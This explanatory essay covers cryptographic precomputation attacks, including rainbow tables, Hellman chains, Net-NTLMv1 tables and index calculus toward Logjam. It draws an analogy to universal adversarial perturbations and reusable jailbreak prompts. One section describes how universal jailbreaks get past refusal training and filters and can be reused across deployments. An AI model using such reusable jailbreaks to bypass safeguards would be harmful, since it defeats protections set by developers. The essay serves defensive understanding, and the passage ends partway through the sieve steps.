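# Precomputation attacks in cryptography, from rainbow tables to Logjam, as models for universal perturbations and shared jailbreak prompts

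## Background: password hashes, key exchange and inputs that fool models

In a precomputation attack on a security system, the attacker does the heaviest computation before knowing which target to break, then stores the result and reuses it on every suitable target. This is worthwhile when many targets share an element. If a million people protect their passwords with the same public function, the attacker can use the same work on that function against all of them.

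Cryptographers have known about precomputation attacks for decades. An early example is the use of tables to reverse password hashes, and a later one is the Logjam attack of 2015. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of computing on one widely used prime number, they could break an individual connection that relied on it in about a minute. Machine learning has attacks that look similar. A single faint pattern can make an image classifier err on most of the pictures an attacker adds it to, and a single prompt can make a chatbot answer many different requests it would otherwise refuse.

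A "target" here is one thing the attacker wants to break: one stored password, one key exchange, one image, or one refused request sent to one deployed model.

### Storing a password without storing it

Early systems checked passwords by comparing what the user typed with a file of the passwords themselves, which was risky. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes a software error in the early 1960s that swapped two administrators' temporary files on a time-sharing system at MIT. For a while, every terminal printed the whole password file at login.

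The remedy is a one-way function. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, call a function f one-way if anyone can easily compute f(x) from x, but for almost every output y it is computationally infeasible to find any x with f(x) = y. This differs from the usual mathematical sense of "not invertible", which means that several inputs share one output. A function that sends every input to the same output is not invertible in that sense, but it gives no protection because every guess is right.

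When a user picks a password, the system computes H(password), where H is a one-way function. It stores the result, called the password's hash, and discards the password. At each login it applies H to what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. H can be public. A thief who copies the file of hashes cannot log in by typing one, because the login program will apply H to it and get a different value.

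The thief can still guess. H is easy to compute in the forward direction, so anyone with the file can hash each of N candidate passwords and look for a match. This is called exhaustive search. It takes at most N evaluations of H, and about N/2 on average if the password is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Morris and Thompson, who built the Unix password system at Bell Laboratories, timed one trial at 1.25 milliseconds on a minicomputer of the day. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, strings of six lower-case letters, so trying them all took 107 hours. Trying every string of six characters drawn from all 95 printable ones would have taken 29 years, while trying a dictionary of 250,000 words took five minutes.

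People choose some passwords far more often than others, so a dictionary was the better choice for an attacker. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected, 86 percent were very short, made of a few letters, or present in some dictionary or list of names. The difficulty of a search depends on how many passwords can actually occur. Morris and Thompson also describe an installation that tried to prevent weak choices by issuing random eight-character passwords, which would have taken 112 years to search in full. But its random number generator had so few possible starting values that a friendly user recovered every password with about a minute of machine time.

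Morris and Thompson also noticed that testing one hashed guess against an entire file takes hardly more work than testing it against a single entry. If an attacker hashed a dictionary in advance, they wrote, new passwords would be cracked "in milliseconds when they appear". This is a precomputation attack, but storing a hash for every candidate becomes difficult when N is large, a problem that rainbow tables address. The standard defence is a salt, a random number that the system picks for each password, stores openly beside the hash and feeds into H along with the password, so that a single precomputed table no longer works against every user. The current *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* from NIST, the US standards institute, require a salt of at least 32 bits. The original Unix salt had 12.

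### Agreeing on a key in public

The second piece of cryptography is key exchange, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key even if someone reads every message between them. Diffie and Hellman gave a method in the same 1976 paper. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number p and a base g. Alice picks a secret exponent a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. Bob picks a secret exponent b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret exponent, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p.

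With small numbers the whole exchange fits on a scrap of paper. Let p = 29 and g = 2.

- Alice picks a = 5. Since 2⁵ = 32, which leaves remainder 3, she sends 3.
- Bob picks b = 12. Since 2¹² = 4,096, which leaves remainder 7, he sends 7.
- Alice computes 7⁵ = 16,807, which leaves remainder 16.
- Bob computes 3¹² = 531,441, which also leaves remainder 16.

The shared key is 16. An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7, but has no obvious way to compute the key from them. Multiplying the two messages, 3 and 7, gives 21, which is 2 to the power a + b (mod 29), but the key is 2 to the power ab (mod 29).

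The eavesdropper can find the key by recovering either exponent, since each party needs only their own secret exponent to compute it. To find Alice's, the eavesdropper lists the powers of 2 modulo 29, which run 2, 4, 8, 16, 3, and stops at the fifth because Alice sent 3. So a = 5. The eavesdropper then does what Alice did, raising Bob's 7 to the fifth power modulo 29, and gets the key, 16.

The exponent x in y = gˣ mod p is called the discrete logarithm of y. With p = 29, anyone can find it by hand. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman estimated that legitimate users would need at most 400 multiplications per exponentiation, while an attacker using the best method the two knew would need about 10³⁰ operations. Better methods have since greatly reduced the attacker's number. Nobody has proved that an eavesdropper must compute a discrete logarithm to learn the key, but according to Adrian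 and colleagues, computing one is still the best attack known.

Alice and Bob choose their own a and b, but everyone can use the same p and g, and in practice millions of servers used the same few primes. The step that takes the most computation in finding a discrete logarithm depends only on p. An attacker can therefore do that step once for a widely used prime and reuse the result, as with a precomputed table for an unsalted hash function.

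### Small changes that fool a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label. Today it is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. The NIST (2025) glossary defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified so that the model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), adding a small perturbation to a photograph of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon, though the picture still shows a panda. The same paper points out that the change can be visible, as long as the correct label stays the same.

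Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error. They also found that a perturbation made for one network could fool another trained on different pictures. An attack's success on a model it was not made for is called transfer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a barely visible change to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score w·x by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. An attacker changes every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a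 weight and d is the number of pixel values. If ε is 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, m is 0.01 and d is 100,000, the score rises by 7, although each pixel value has changed by only 0.7 percent of its range. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the attacker has to know, or guess well, which weights are positive and which are negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, and then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε at 0.25, this one-step method made one type of network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images of handwritten digits. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

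An ordinary adversarial example is computed from the gradient for one image, so the attacker must repeat the work for each new image, much as someone guessing salted passwords must repeat the work for each password. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that an attacker can instead find a single perturbation that fools a network on most natural images. NIST uses the term "functional attack" for the broader class of attacks optimized over a set of data instead of a single data point.

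### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt. Its developer will want it to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. One way to do this is to train the model further so that it tends to decline such requests but still answers others, which is called refusal training. The refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned, so every copy of the model has it.

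Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that screen a model's prompts and answers. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, has an input filter that reads the prompt and an output filter that checks the answer as the model produces it. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges the output together with the conversation that led to it. Because filters sit outside the model, overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off, as SecurityWeek reported in 2026 in connection with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But NIST warns that attackers can fool detection systems too, and that these systems may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

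A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of prompting, that gets around these restrictions. In a 2026 draft of a severity scale, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include both refusals and filters. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, and others, called universal, work for many. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

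It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has succeeded. A stolen password can be tested by logging in, and a panda labelled a gibbon is plainly wrong, but someone has to judge whether the reply to a jailbreak prompt contains what the model was supposed to withhold. In the Fable 5 case, a researcher shared apparent successes, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest held only general information already in public sources. Jailbreak success rates therefore mean little unless they are reported with the rule for counting a success.

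### What reuse does to the price

Call the one-time cost of a precomputation P and the work still needed for each target afterwards T. Breaking n targets costs P + nT in all, so the average, or amortized, cost per target is

P/n + T.

Suppose an attacker can break any one target from scratch in 1,000 hours of computing, or spend 10,000 hours on preparation and then break each target in one hour. For a single target, the attack with preparation takes 10,001 hours instead of 1,000. With ten targets, it averages 1,001 hours per target, so the two methods are almost even. From eleven targets on, preparation saves time. The average falls to 11 hours at 1,000 targets and to barely more than one hour at a million. In general, if breaking a target takes C hours from scratch, or T hours after P hours of preparation, then preparation saves time when the number of targets, n, exceeds P/(C − T).

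As n grows, P contributes less to the average, which approaches T. An attack that looks impractical against one target may therefore be practical against many. But all n targets must share whatever the precomputation depended on, such as a hash function, a prime or a set of weights. The formula also holds only if the stored result works every time. If it works on only half the targets, the average work per success doubles.

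Researchers at the security company Sophos applied this reasoning to language models in 2025. Vörös (2025) observed in *Locking it down* that many firms build products on the same few models with little customization, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and reuse it across many deployments, as with a rainbow table. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) announced Vörös's October talk, "LLM Salting: From Rainbow Tables to Jailbreaks".

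The comparison is about how much work the attacks take. Attackers use a rainbow table to recover a password and compute a discrete logarithm to recover an exponent. A jailbreak recovers no secret; it is an input that works, perhaps on most requests and perhaps only until the developer changes the model or its filters. Which features of the cryptographic attacks also apply to reusable adversarial inputs: the shared parameter, the one-time computation, the reuse across targets?

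## Time-memory tradeoffs and rainbow tables

The two simplest attacks on a password hash make opposite tradeoffs between time and memory. Exhaustive search stores nothing but starts over with every new hash. A sorted list of all N candidates and their hashes reduces each attack to a single lookup, but the list can be too large to be practical. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in the 1970s, has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, and *Into The Rainbow* (Knecht, 2026) gives the size of a complete list as over 1,000 petabytes.

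In a time-memory tradeoff, the attacker works through all the candidates once in advance, stores only a small part of the results, and recomputes whatever else is needed when a hash arrives. Hellman published the first general method of this kind in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980).

### Hellman's chains

Hellman's method links candidate passwords into long chains that the attacker can rebuild from their first member. H turns a password into a hash, and a reduction function, R, turns that hash into another candidate password to continue the chain. R does not reverse H, and almost any fast function will do. With DES, the "password" is a 56-bit key and the "hash" is the 64-bit result of encrypting a fixed block of text with that key, so R can drop the last eight bits.

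Hashing and reducing in turn gives a chain of candidates x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each equal to R(H(x)) for the x before it. The attacker picks m random starting points, follows each one for t steps, and stores only the first and last member of each chain, sorted by the last. When a hash y arrives, the attacker

1. computes R(y) and looks for it among the stored endpoints;
2. if it is not there, applies H and R once more and looks again, for up to t rounds;
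3. on finding an endpoint, goes back to the start of that chain and recomputes it until H gives y. The candidate that went into H at that step is the password.

This works because the rule always gives the same output for the same input. If y appeared anywhere in a chain during precomputation, following the rule from y leads to that chain's endpoint.

Chains can merge, however. H and R scatter the candidates more or less at random, so two chains eventually reach the same candidate, and from there on they are identical. The attacker has then computed a whole chain but gained only the part before the merge. Barkan, Biham and Shamir explain in *Rigorous Bounds on Cryptanalytic Time/Memory Tradeoffs* when this becomes a problem. A table with m chains of length t contains about mt candidates. A new chain adds t more, each with a chance of about mt/N of matching one already in the table, so a merge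 is likely once mt² is about as large as N. At that point the table covers only about one candidate in t, and adding more chains is mostly wasted work.

Hellman's answer was to build about t tables, each with its own reduction function. The same candidate may still appear in two tables, but the chains continue differently afterwards, because R is different, so they do not merge. Let S be the size of what the attacker stores, counted in pairs of start and end points, and T the number of steps per lookup. With t tables of m chains, S = mt. The attacker may have to take t steps in each of t tables, so T = t². Putting these into mt² = N gives

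S²T = N².

If m and t both equal the cube root of N, then S and T both equal N^(2/3). For a trillion candidates, the attacker would build 10,000 tables, each with 10,000 chains of 10,000 steps. The attacker would then store 100 million pairs and take about 100 million steps per hash, instead of storing a trillion entries or taking a trillion steps. The precomputation still takes about N steps, as many as an exhaustive search.

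The attacker also gives up the certainty of finding the password. Hellman calculated that, at mt² = N, about 80 percent of the entries in a table are distinct, so a single table misses a given password with probability 1 − 0.8/t. All t tables miss it with probability of about e^(−0.8), or 45 percent, so the attack succeeds 55 percent of the time. Barkan and colleagues point out that this calculation treats the tables as independent, though they all use the same H. Simulations still agree with it. Extra tables raise the coverage, the share of candidates that the stored result can recover. In a small test, Hellman cut DES down to a 10-bit key, or 1,024 possible keys, and built tables of ten chains with ten steps each. A single table covered between 6.8 and 9.1 percent of the keys, and twenty together covered 81.3 percent.

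A lookup can also produce a false alarm, which happens when the path from y merges with a stored chain that doesn't contain y and so reaches the same endpoint. The attacker can detect this only by rebuilding the chain and finding that y isn't in it. Hellman showed that false alarms increase the expected work of a lookup by at most 50 percent.

Hellman also estimated the cost of an attack on DES. His proposed machine would use about $4 million of ordinary parts, including 100 tape drives and 10,000 magnetic tapes. It would spend just over a year on the precomputation and then find 100 keys a day. He estimated that each key would cost $10, within a range of $1 to $100, compared with $5,000 by exhaustive search. But these prices assume that the machine runs at full capacity for five years and finds over 180,000 keys, so someone who needed only one key would still have to pay $4 million for the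 machine.

The attack also requires the message to contain a particular block of text, such as eight spaces or a login prompt, because the table holds only encryptions of that block. Hellman noted that a sender could easily defeat the method by starting each message with a random value that affects all the encryption that follows; a salt serves the same purpose for passwords.

### Rivest's distinguished points

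During a lookup, Hellman's attacker searches the stored endpoints after every step, up to t² times in total. If the tables are on disk, these searches take most of the time, because a random disk read can be many orders of magnitude slower than computing H. In 1982 Ronald Rivest suggested ending each chain at a "distinguished point", a value with some property that is easy to check, such as ten leading zero bits. About one value in 1,024 has that property. The attacker computes forward from y until reaching a distinguished point and searches the table only for that value, which takes one disk access per table instead of up to t.

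Merges also become easy to spot, because two chains that have merged stop at the same distinguished point. The attacker can therefore discard duplicates while building the table, as Standaert and Quisquater note in *Time-Memory Tradeoffs*. The attacker can also detect a chain that loops, because it never reaches a distinguished point.

The drawback is that chains now vary in length, and longer chains are more likely to merge with others. In one experiment in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin started with 16 million chains of 4,666 steps and removed every merge, keeping the longest chain each time. Only 2 percent of the chains survived, and their average length had fallen to 386.

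Barkan and colleagues exploited the variation in chain length by computing far more chains than they needed and keeping only the longest, so that fewer tables covered the same number of candidates. Lookups became four times faster with about nine times the usual precomputation, but only six times faster with 43 times the usual precomputation.

For two decades these ideas remained mostly theoretical. Standaert, Rouvroy and colleagues wrote in *A Time-Memory Tradeoff Using Distinguished Points* (2002) that Hellman's procedure was well known but "did not lead to realistic implementations". A year later, Oechslin built an implementation that ran on an office computer.

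### A different reduction function at every step

A rainbow table uses a different reduction function at each position in a chain, with R₁ after the first hash, R₂ after the second, and so on. If two chains reach the same candidate at different positions, the next reduction functions differ, so the chains separate again. They merge only if they reach it at the same position. For chains of length t, a collision has a 1 in t chance of occurring at the same position in both. One rainbow table with mt chains can therefore replace t of Hellman's tables with m chains each, with about the same coverage.

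As a toy example, suppose that passwords are the numbers from 0 to 99, that H(x) = x² + 7 mod 101, and that Rᵢ(y) = y + i mod 100. A three-step chain starting at 12 runs as follows.

- H(12) = 151 mod 101 = 50, and R₁(50) = 51.
- H(51) = 2,608 mod 101 = 83, and R₂(83) = 85.
- H(85) = 7,232 mod 101 = 61, and R₃(61) = 64.

The chain is 12, 51, 85, 64. The attacker stores the pair (12, 64) and forgets the rest.

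Later the attacker steals the hash 83. It could have come up at any of the three positions, so the attacker tries them all, starting from the end. If 83 was the third hash, the endpoint would be R₃(83) = 86, which is not in the table. If it was the second, the chain would continue with R₂(83) = 85, then H(85) = 61, then R₃(61) = 64. That endpoint is in the table, next to the starting point 12. The attacker recomputes the chain from 12, gets 51 after one step, and finds that H(51) = 83. The password is 51. (In this tiny system 50 also hashes to 83, and would open the account just as well.)

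A second chain, starting from 51, runs 51, 84, 96, 35. Both chains contain 51, but it is followed by 85 in the first and 84 in the second, so the chains do not merge. With R₁ at every step, as in one of Hellman's tables, the chains would have been 12, 51, 84, 95 and 51, 84, 95, 44, and the second would have added almost nothing to the first.

The same table can produce a false alarm. The password 20 has the hash 3. If 3 were the second hash in a chain, the chain would continue with R₂(3) = 5, H(5) = 32 and R₃(32) = 35, which is a stored endpoint. But when the attacker rebuilds that chain from 51, the hashes are 83, 94 and 32, none of which is 3. The remaining position leads to 29, which is not an endpoint, so the table does not cover 20 and the search fails.

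Because each position has its own function, the attacker has to start a new trial for each one. The trial for the last position takes no further hashing, the one before it takes one hash, and so on up to t − 1. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (t − 1) = t(t − 1)/2.

Searching t of Hellman's tables takes t² steps, and searching the rainbow table takes half as many. For Oechslin's chain length of 4,666, that is 10.9 million steps instead of 21.8 million. The attacker also looks up stored endpoints only t times instead of t². Distinguished points reduce the lookups by the same amount, but their chains vary in length, while rainbow chains are all the same length. Rainbow chains also cannot loop, because each reduction function occurs only once in a chain.

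Whether the factor of two is a real gain depends on how the attacker stores the tables. Barkan and colleagues observe that starting points in Hellman's scheme need only half as many bits, because part of each one can be its table's number. The saved memory can hold more chains. Since S²T = N², doubling S cuts T to a quarter, which is enough to cancel the rainbow table's advantage. They add that other things, such as the rate of false alarms, also affect the comparison in practice. In Oechslin's measurements, these mattered more than the factor of two.

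Avoine's *Cracking Passwords with Time-memory Trade-offs* gives about 86 percent as the highest expected coverage of a single rainbow table without merges when chains are long, however many starting points the attacker tries. To get close to 100 percent, the attacker needs several tables with different sets of reduction functions.

### LanManager

Oechslin tested his tables on LanManager hashes, which older versions of Windows stored and Windows still supported in 2003 for compatibility. LanManager allowed passwords of up to 14 characters. Using upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, there are 62¹⁴ passwords of that length, or about 2⁸³, far too many for any table. Three decisions in LanManager's design made the attack feasible on a desktop computer.

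LanManager split the password into two pieces of seven characters and hashed each piece separately. An attacker could therefore break the pieces one at a time, so a 14-character password was only twice as hard to break as a seven-character one. Seven letters and digits allow 62⁷ possibilities, about 2⁴², but LanManager first converted lower-case letters to capitals. That left 36 characters and about 80 billion possibilities for each piece, which Oechslin rounds up to 2³⁷. LanManager then used each piece as a DES key to encrypt a constant that was the same for every user on every machine. Because there was no salt, an attacker could use one set of tables against every user.

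Oechslin first compared a single rainbow table of 38 million chains with 4,666 distinguished-point tables that held the same amount of data, running both on the hashes of 500 random passwords. The rainbow table recovered 78.8 percent of the passwords and took 12.9 seconds per hash on average, while the distinguished-point tables recovered 75.8 percent and took 96.1 seconds. The rainbow table's structure accounts for only a factor of two in this roughly sevenfold speedup. The rest came from spending less time on false alarms. The distinguished-point tables produced 2.6 times as many, and each took almost four times as much hashing to rule out, because the attacker does not know how long the chain is and has to rebuild all of it.

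For his main result, Oechslin built five rainbow tables with 35 million chains each. They took up 1.4 GB, fitted on two CD-ROMs, and had a calculated coverage of 99.9 percent. In a separate test, again with 500 passwords, he recovered all of them in an average of 13.6 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for distinguished points. He also tried searching the five tables in parallel, one position at a time. This reduced the hash evaluations per password from 11.8 million to 7.4 million, but it took 66 seconds because his workstation had 500 MB of memory and had to keep fetching parts of the tables from disk.

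The precomputation took about ten times as much work as hashing every candidate once. Oechslin could have reduced this to three times by accepting 90 percent coverage. At his reported rate of 700,000 hashes a second, computing the tables takes about two weeks, while an exhaustive search takes 16 hours on average. By the formula P/(C − T) from the previous section, the tables save time overall from the 21st password. The tables that Avoine describes are faster to use, at 0.226 seconds per LanManager hash. But they took 33 days to compute on a machine that could find a password by exhaustive search in two and a quarter hours, so they save time overall only after about 350 passwords.

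These figures assume that the hashes arrive one after another. An attacker who steals a whole file of unsalted hashes can hash each candidate once and compare it with all of them, as Morris and Thompson noticed in 1979. On Oechslin's machine, that would take 32 hours for the entire file. A rainbow table needs a separate lookup for every hash, so the security project Openwall points out that it may be quicker not to use one when there are a very large number of unsalted hashes.

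Avoine lists cases in which a time-memory tradeoff makes sense. The attacker may want to repeat the attack many times, or may have only a short while to carry it out, such as a victim's lunch break. The attacker may also have little computing power but be able to download tables that somebody else has made. In that last case the attacker does none of the precomputation, and whoever does it once can share the tables with everyone.

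### Tables for a network login

In January 2026 Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google, released rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1, an old protocol for logging in over Windows networks. Cryptanalysts had found the protocol weak by 1999, but Mandiant's consultants still come across organizations that use it. Losby (2026) explains in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* that the company released the tables to push these organizations to drop it. Before then, showing that a network was vulnerable often meant sending sensitive data to an outside service or buying expensive hardware.

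In Net-NTLMv1, the server sends the client an eight-byte challenge. The client splits the stored hash of the user's password into three DES keys, encrypts the challenge with each key and sends back the three results. Someone who recovers the three keys has the password hash and can use it to take over the account. The third key contains only two unknown bytes, so it has only 65,536 possible values. The other two are full 56-bit keys.

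The challenge should work like a salt. A table of DES encryptions works for only one block of plaintext, so it is practically useless if the server picks a new block at random as the challenge for each login. But the client will answer any machine it takes for the server, so an attacker posing as the server can always send the challenge the tables were built for.

A salt can be public, but the attacker must not be able to choose it. A thief who steals a password hash and its salt cannot change the salt that was used to compute the hash. In a login protocol, however, the random value may come from the other side of the connection, which may be the attacker. A client avoids this weakness by mixing in its own random value, so that no single party decides what the client encrypts.

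Knecht, writing for the security company SpecterOps, reports that the tables number 4,096 and take up a little over 2 GB each, or 8.8 TB in total. Each contains 134 million chains of 881,689 links. Together the chains run through about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ (2^58.75) keys, 6.7 times the number of DES keys. The surplus makes up for collisions and brings the coverage to 99.9 percent. The tables need roughly one part in 120,000 of the space that a complete list would take.

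To recover a key, the attacker first computes the endpoint the ciphertext would lead to from each possible position in a chain. By the formula above, this takes about 390 billion DES encryptions, compared with 72 quadrillion for searching every key. The attacker then looks up these endpoints in the tables, finds a few million candidate chains, and rebuilds each one as far as the position in question. Nearly all the candidates are false alarms. In one that Knecht traced, two different ciphertexts at the same position produced chains that stayed separate for more than 91,000 links before merging.

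With two fast drives and a consumer graphics card, Knecht needed about an hour per ciphertext, including 45 minutes to search the tables. Losby reports a time of under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. Disk speed is still the limit, as it was for Rivest in 1982, and Knecht got much shorter times by spreading the tables over several drives.

Mobile phone networks have the same weakness. In *Time-Memory Trade-Offs Sound the Death Knell for GPRS and GSM*, Avoine, Carpent and colleagues (2024) studied the 64-bit keys that protect calls and data on second-generation networks. They estimated from benchmarks that 600 graphics cards could compute 100 TB of rainbow tables in 289 days. Attackers could then use the tables to break a quarter of data sessions in about five minutes each. With 2,400 cards and 348 days, the share would rise to three quarters, and each attack would take 14 minutes.

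These figures apply to networks that always start the encryption from the value zero. A well-configured network picks a random 32-bit value instead, which reduces an eavesdropper's chance of breaking a given session to one in four billion. But an attacker who actively interferes with the connection can get around this and attack every new session. Avoine and colleagues also tested commercial equipment and found that some of it either never changed the value or sent a "new" value that was again zero.

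### When direct search catches up

For many password hashes, rainbow tables have become unnecessary because computers can now search every candidate about as quickly. *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* (Amirazizi and Hellman, 1988) had already shown that the usual tradeoffs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, because an attacker could spend the money for memory on processors instead. A table with N^(2/3) entries lets one processor find a password in N^(2/3) steps, but N^(2/3) processors working in parallel could search all N candidates in N^(1/3) steps. Tables were still useful in 1988 because a processor cost far more than a word of memory, but graphics cards later made parallel search more practical by putting thousands of small processors on one board.

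The blog post *The Rainbow Table Is Dead* (2011) estimated that three graphics cards, costing about $2,100 in total, could try every eight-character password from a set of 77 characters in 3.4 days. The passwords were hashed with SHA-256, a standard fast hash function, and a salt, so no table would have helped. The post also stressed that direct search needs almost no preparation, whereas a table must be computed and stored before use. Oechslin himself co-authored *Limites des tables Rainbow et dépassement par l'utilisation de méthodes probabilistes optimisées* (Tissieres, Oechslin and Lestringant, 2013), which concluded that rainbow tables seemed to be at a dead end. The paper's conventional tables for eight-character passwords had taken three graphics cards six months to compute and filled 2 TB.

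They dealt with this by leaving out unlikely passwords. They studied leaked password lists for common patterns, such as a capital letter followed by lowercase letters and a digit, and wrote reduction functions that produce only candidates fitting the more likely patterns. A 600 MB set of these tables recovered 74.8 percent of the passwords in one large leak, compared with 70.4 percent for conventional tables. It also did better on two other leaks, but on a fourth it recovered only 30.6 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for conventional tables. A small table can therefore cover most of the targets an attacker will meet, but its success depends on how closely those targets resemble the leaked passwords studied.

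*NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0* (slyexe, August 2025) measured 156.7 billion LanManager hashes a second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the card could try the 80 billion candidates that took Oechslin two weeks of precomputation in about half a second, close to the 0.226 seconds that Avoine's tables need. The card computes NTLM, the unsalted hash that replaced LanManager, even faster, and could try all eight-character passwords made of the 95 printable characters in just under seven hours.

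Rainbow tables were still competitive with direct search in *LM Hash Cracking*, an undated comparison by the security company NetSPI, and they ran on a much cheaper machine. NetSPI made 100 LanManager hashes from random passwords. A machine with five graphics cards recovered all the passwords by direct search in 18 minutes and 56 seconds. On a laptop, one rainbow table program took 24 minutes and 5 seconds and missed a password, while another, which used several threads, found them all in 5 minutes and 40 seconds.

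Tables keep their advantage where a search is too long to repeat for every target but short enough to do once. DES is now in this range. A LanManager hash is little more than one DES encryption, so the card in slyexe's benchmark would need about five days to try all 2⁵⁶ keys, compared with Knecht's one hour per ciphertext. There are 256 times as many 64-bit phone keys, so the case for precomputation is even stronger for them. Better methods can also shorten the one-time computation. *Precomputation for Rainbow Tables has Never Been so Fast* describes a method that built a table for 2⁴² candidates in about eight hours, instead of 50, on a 128-core computer.

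### Slow hashes

Direct search and rainbow tables both rely on H being fast. Designers usually want hash functions to be fast, but for passwords this is a mistake. A user who logs in needs only one evaluation of H and will not notice a half-second delay, while an attacker needs billions of evaluations.

Designers therefore make password hashes slow on purpose. In slyexe's benchmark, the graphics card that computed 272 billion NTLM hashes a second was over a million times slower with bcrypt, an older function of this kind, computing only 213,000 a second even at a low setting. Newer functions also need a lot of memory. *RFC 9106*, by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, specifies one called Argon2. The RFC recommends 2 GiB of memory for each hash, or 64 MiB where less is available, along with a 128-bit salt. For server logins, it suggests settings that take half a second on four processor cores.

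The memory requirement limits attacks that use graphics cards. A card can run thousands of small computations at once, but if each needs 2 GiB, a card with 24 GB has room for only eleven. At half a second per hash, one server would need almost 1,300 years to try the 80 billion passwords that a graphics card can now try in half a second with LanManager.

Slow hashing is especially effective against rainbow tables, because they save storage by recomputing hashes during the lookup. Looking up a password in Oechslin's five tables took an average of 11.8 million hash evaluations, which his workstation could do in seconds. If each evaluation took half a second, the same lookup would take 68 days.

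A slow hash still needs a salt. At half a second per word, an attacker could hash Morris and Thompson's 250,000-word dictionary in 35 hours and, without salts, reuse the hashes against every user. With salts, the attacker has to repeat the 35 hours of hashing for each user, but will still find any password that is in the dictionary.

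## Discrete-logarithm precomputation and the Logjam attack

Rainbow tables work because an attacker can run through every likely password in advance. Nobody can do that with the secret exponents in a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, since a 512-bit prime p allows about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. But discrete logarithms have a structure that password hashes lack. Multiplying two numbers modulo p adds their logarithms, so an attacker who knows the logarithms of a few small primes can work out the logarithm of any product of them.

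Adrian and colleagues note in their slides that methods ignoring the structure need about √q steps when there are q possible exponents. For a 512-bit prime, that is about 2²⁵⁶ steps. The same researchers used the structure to break 512-bit exchanges after a week of preparation.

### Index calculus with a small prime

Index calculus is the simplest method of this kind. Let p = 107 and g = 2. Before seeing any key exchange, the attacker picks a list of small primes, here 2, 3, 5 and 7, and computes their logarithms. The logarithm of 2 is 1, because 2 is the base. To get the others, the attacker raises 2 to various powers and keeps the remainders modulo p that factor completely into primes on the list.

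- 2⁷ leaves remainder 21 = 3 × 7, so log 3 + log 7 = 7.
- 2¹¹ leaves remainder 15 = 3 × 5, so log 3 + log 5 = 11.
- 2⁵⁴ leaves remainder 105 = 3 × 5 × 7, so log 3 + log 5 + log 7 = 54.

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one gives log 5 = 47. Then log 3 = 11 − 47 = −36. Since 2¹⁰⁶ leaves remainder 1, the powers of 2 repeat every 106 steps, so the exponent −36 is equivalent to 70. Finally, log 7 = 7 − 70 = −63, which is equivalent to 43. The attacker stores four numbers: log 2 = 1, log 3 = 70, log 5 = 47 and log 7 = 43.

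Now Alice sends 31, a prime not on the list. The attacker keeps doubling it modulo 107 until the result has no prime factors other than 2, 3, 5 and 7. After seven doublings the remainder is 9, or 3 × 3. So log 31 + 7 = 70 + 70 = 140, which is the same as 34 modulo 106, and Alice's secret exponent, log 31, is 34 − 7 = 27.

In another exchange, someone sends 57. Doubling it gives 114, which leaves remainder 7, so log 57 + 1 = 43 and the exponent is 42. The attacker did not have to find or solve any new equations.

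The stored logarithms are useless for any other prime. With p = 109, 2⁷ leaves remainder 19, which does not factor into the four primes, so it no longer gives the first equation. For p = 107, the logarithms work on every possible message, because an attacker who gets a remainder that does not factor into the four primes can multiply by another power of 2 and try again. A rainbow table has no such retry, so it never recovers a password it does not cover.

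### The number field sieve

A number is smooth if all its prime factors are below a chosen bound. Index calculus needs to find smooth remainders, but when p is large, the remainders are nearly as long as p, and numbers of that length are almost never smooth. The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large primes in general, gets its equations from much smaller numbers. It has four stages.

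1. **Polynomial selection.** The attacker chooses two polynomials with integer coefficients that share a root modulo p.
2. **Sieving.** Each pair of integers a and b gives one whole number per polynomial. (The polynomial x² + 1, for instance, gives a² + b².) The attacker searches a vast range of pairs for those in which both numbers are smooth. Because the polynomials share a root modulo p, every such pair gives an equation between logarithms.
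3. **Linear algebra.** The attacker solves all the equations together, which produces a database of logarithms.
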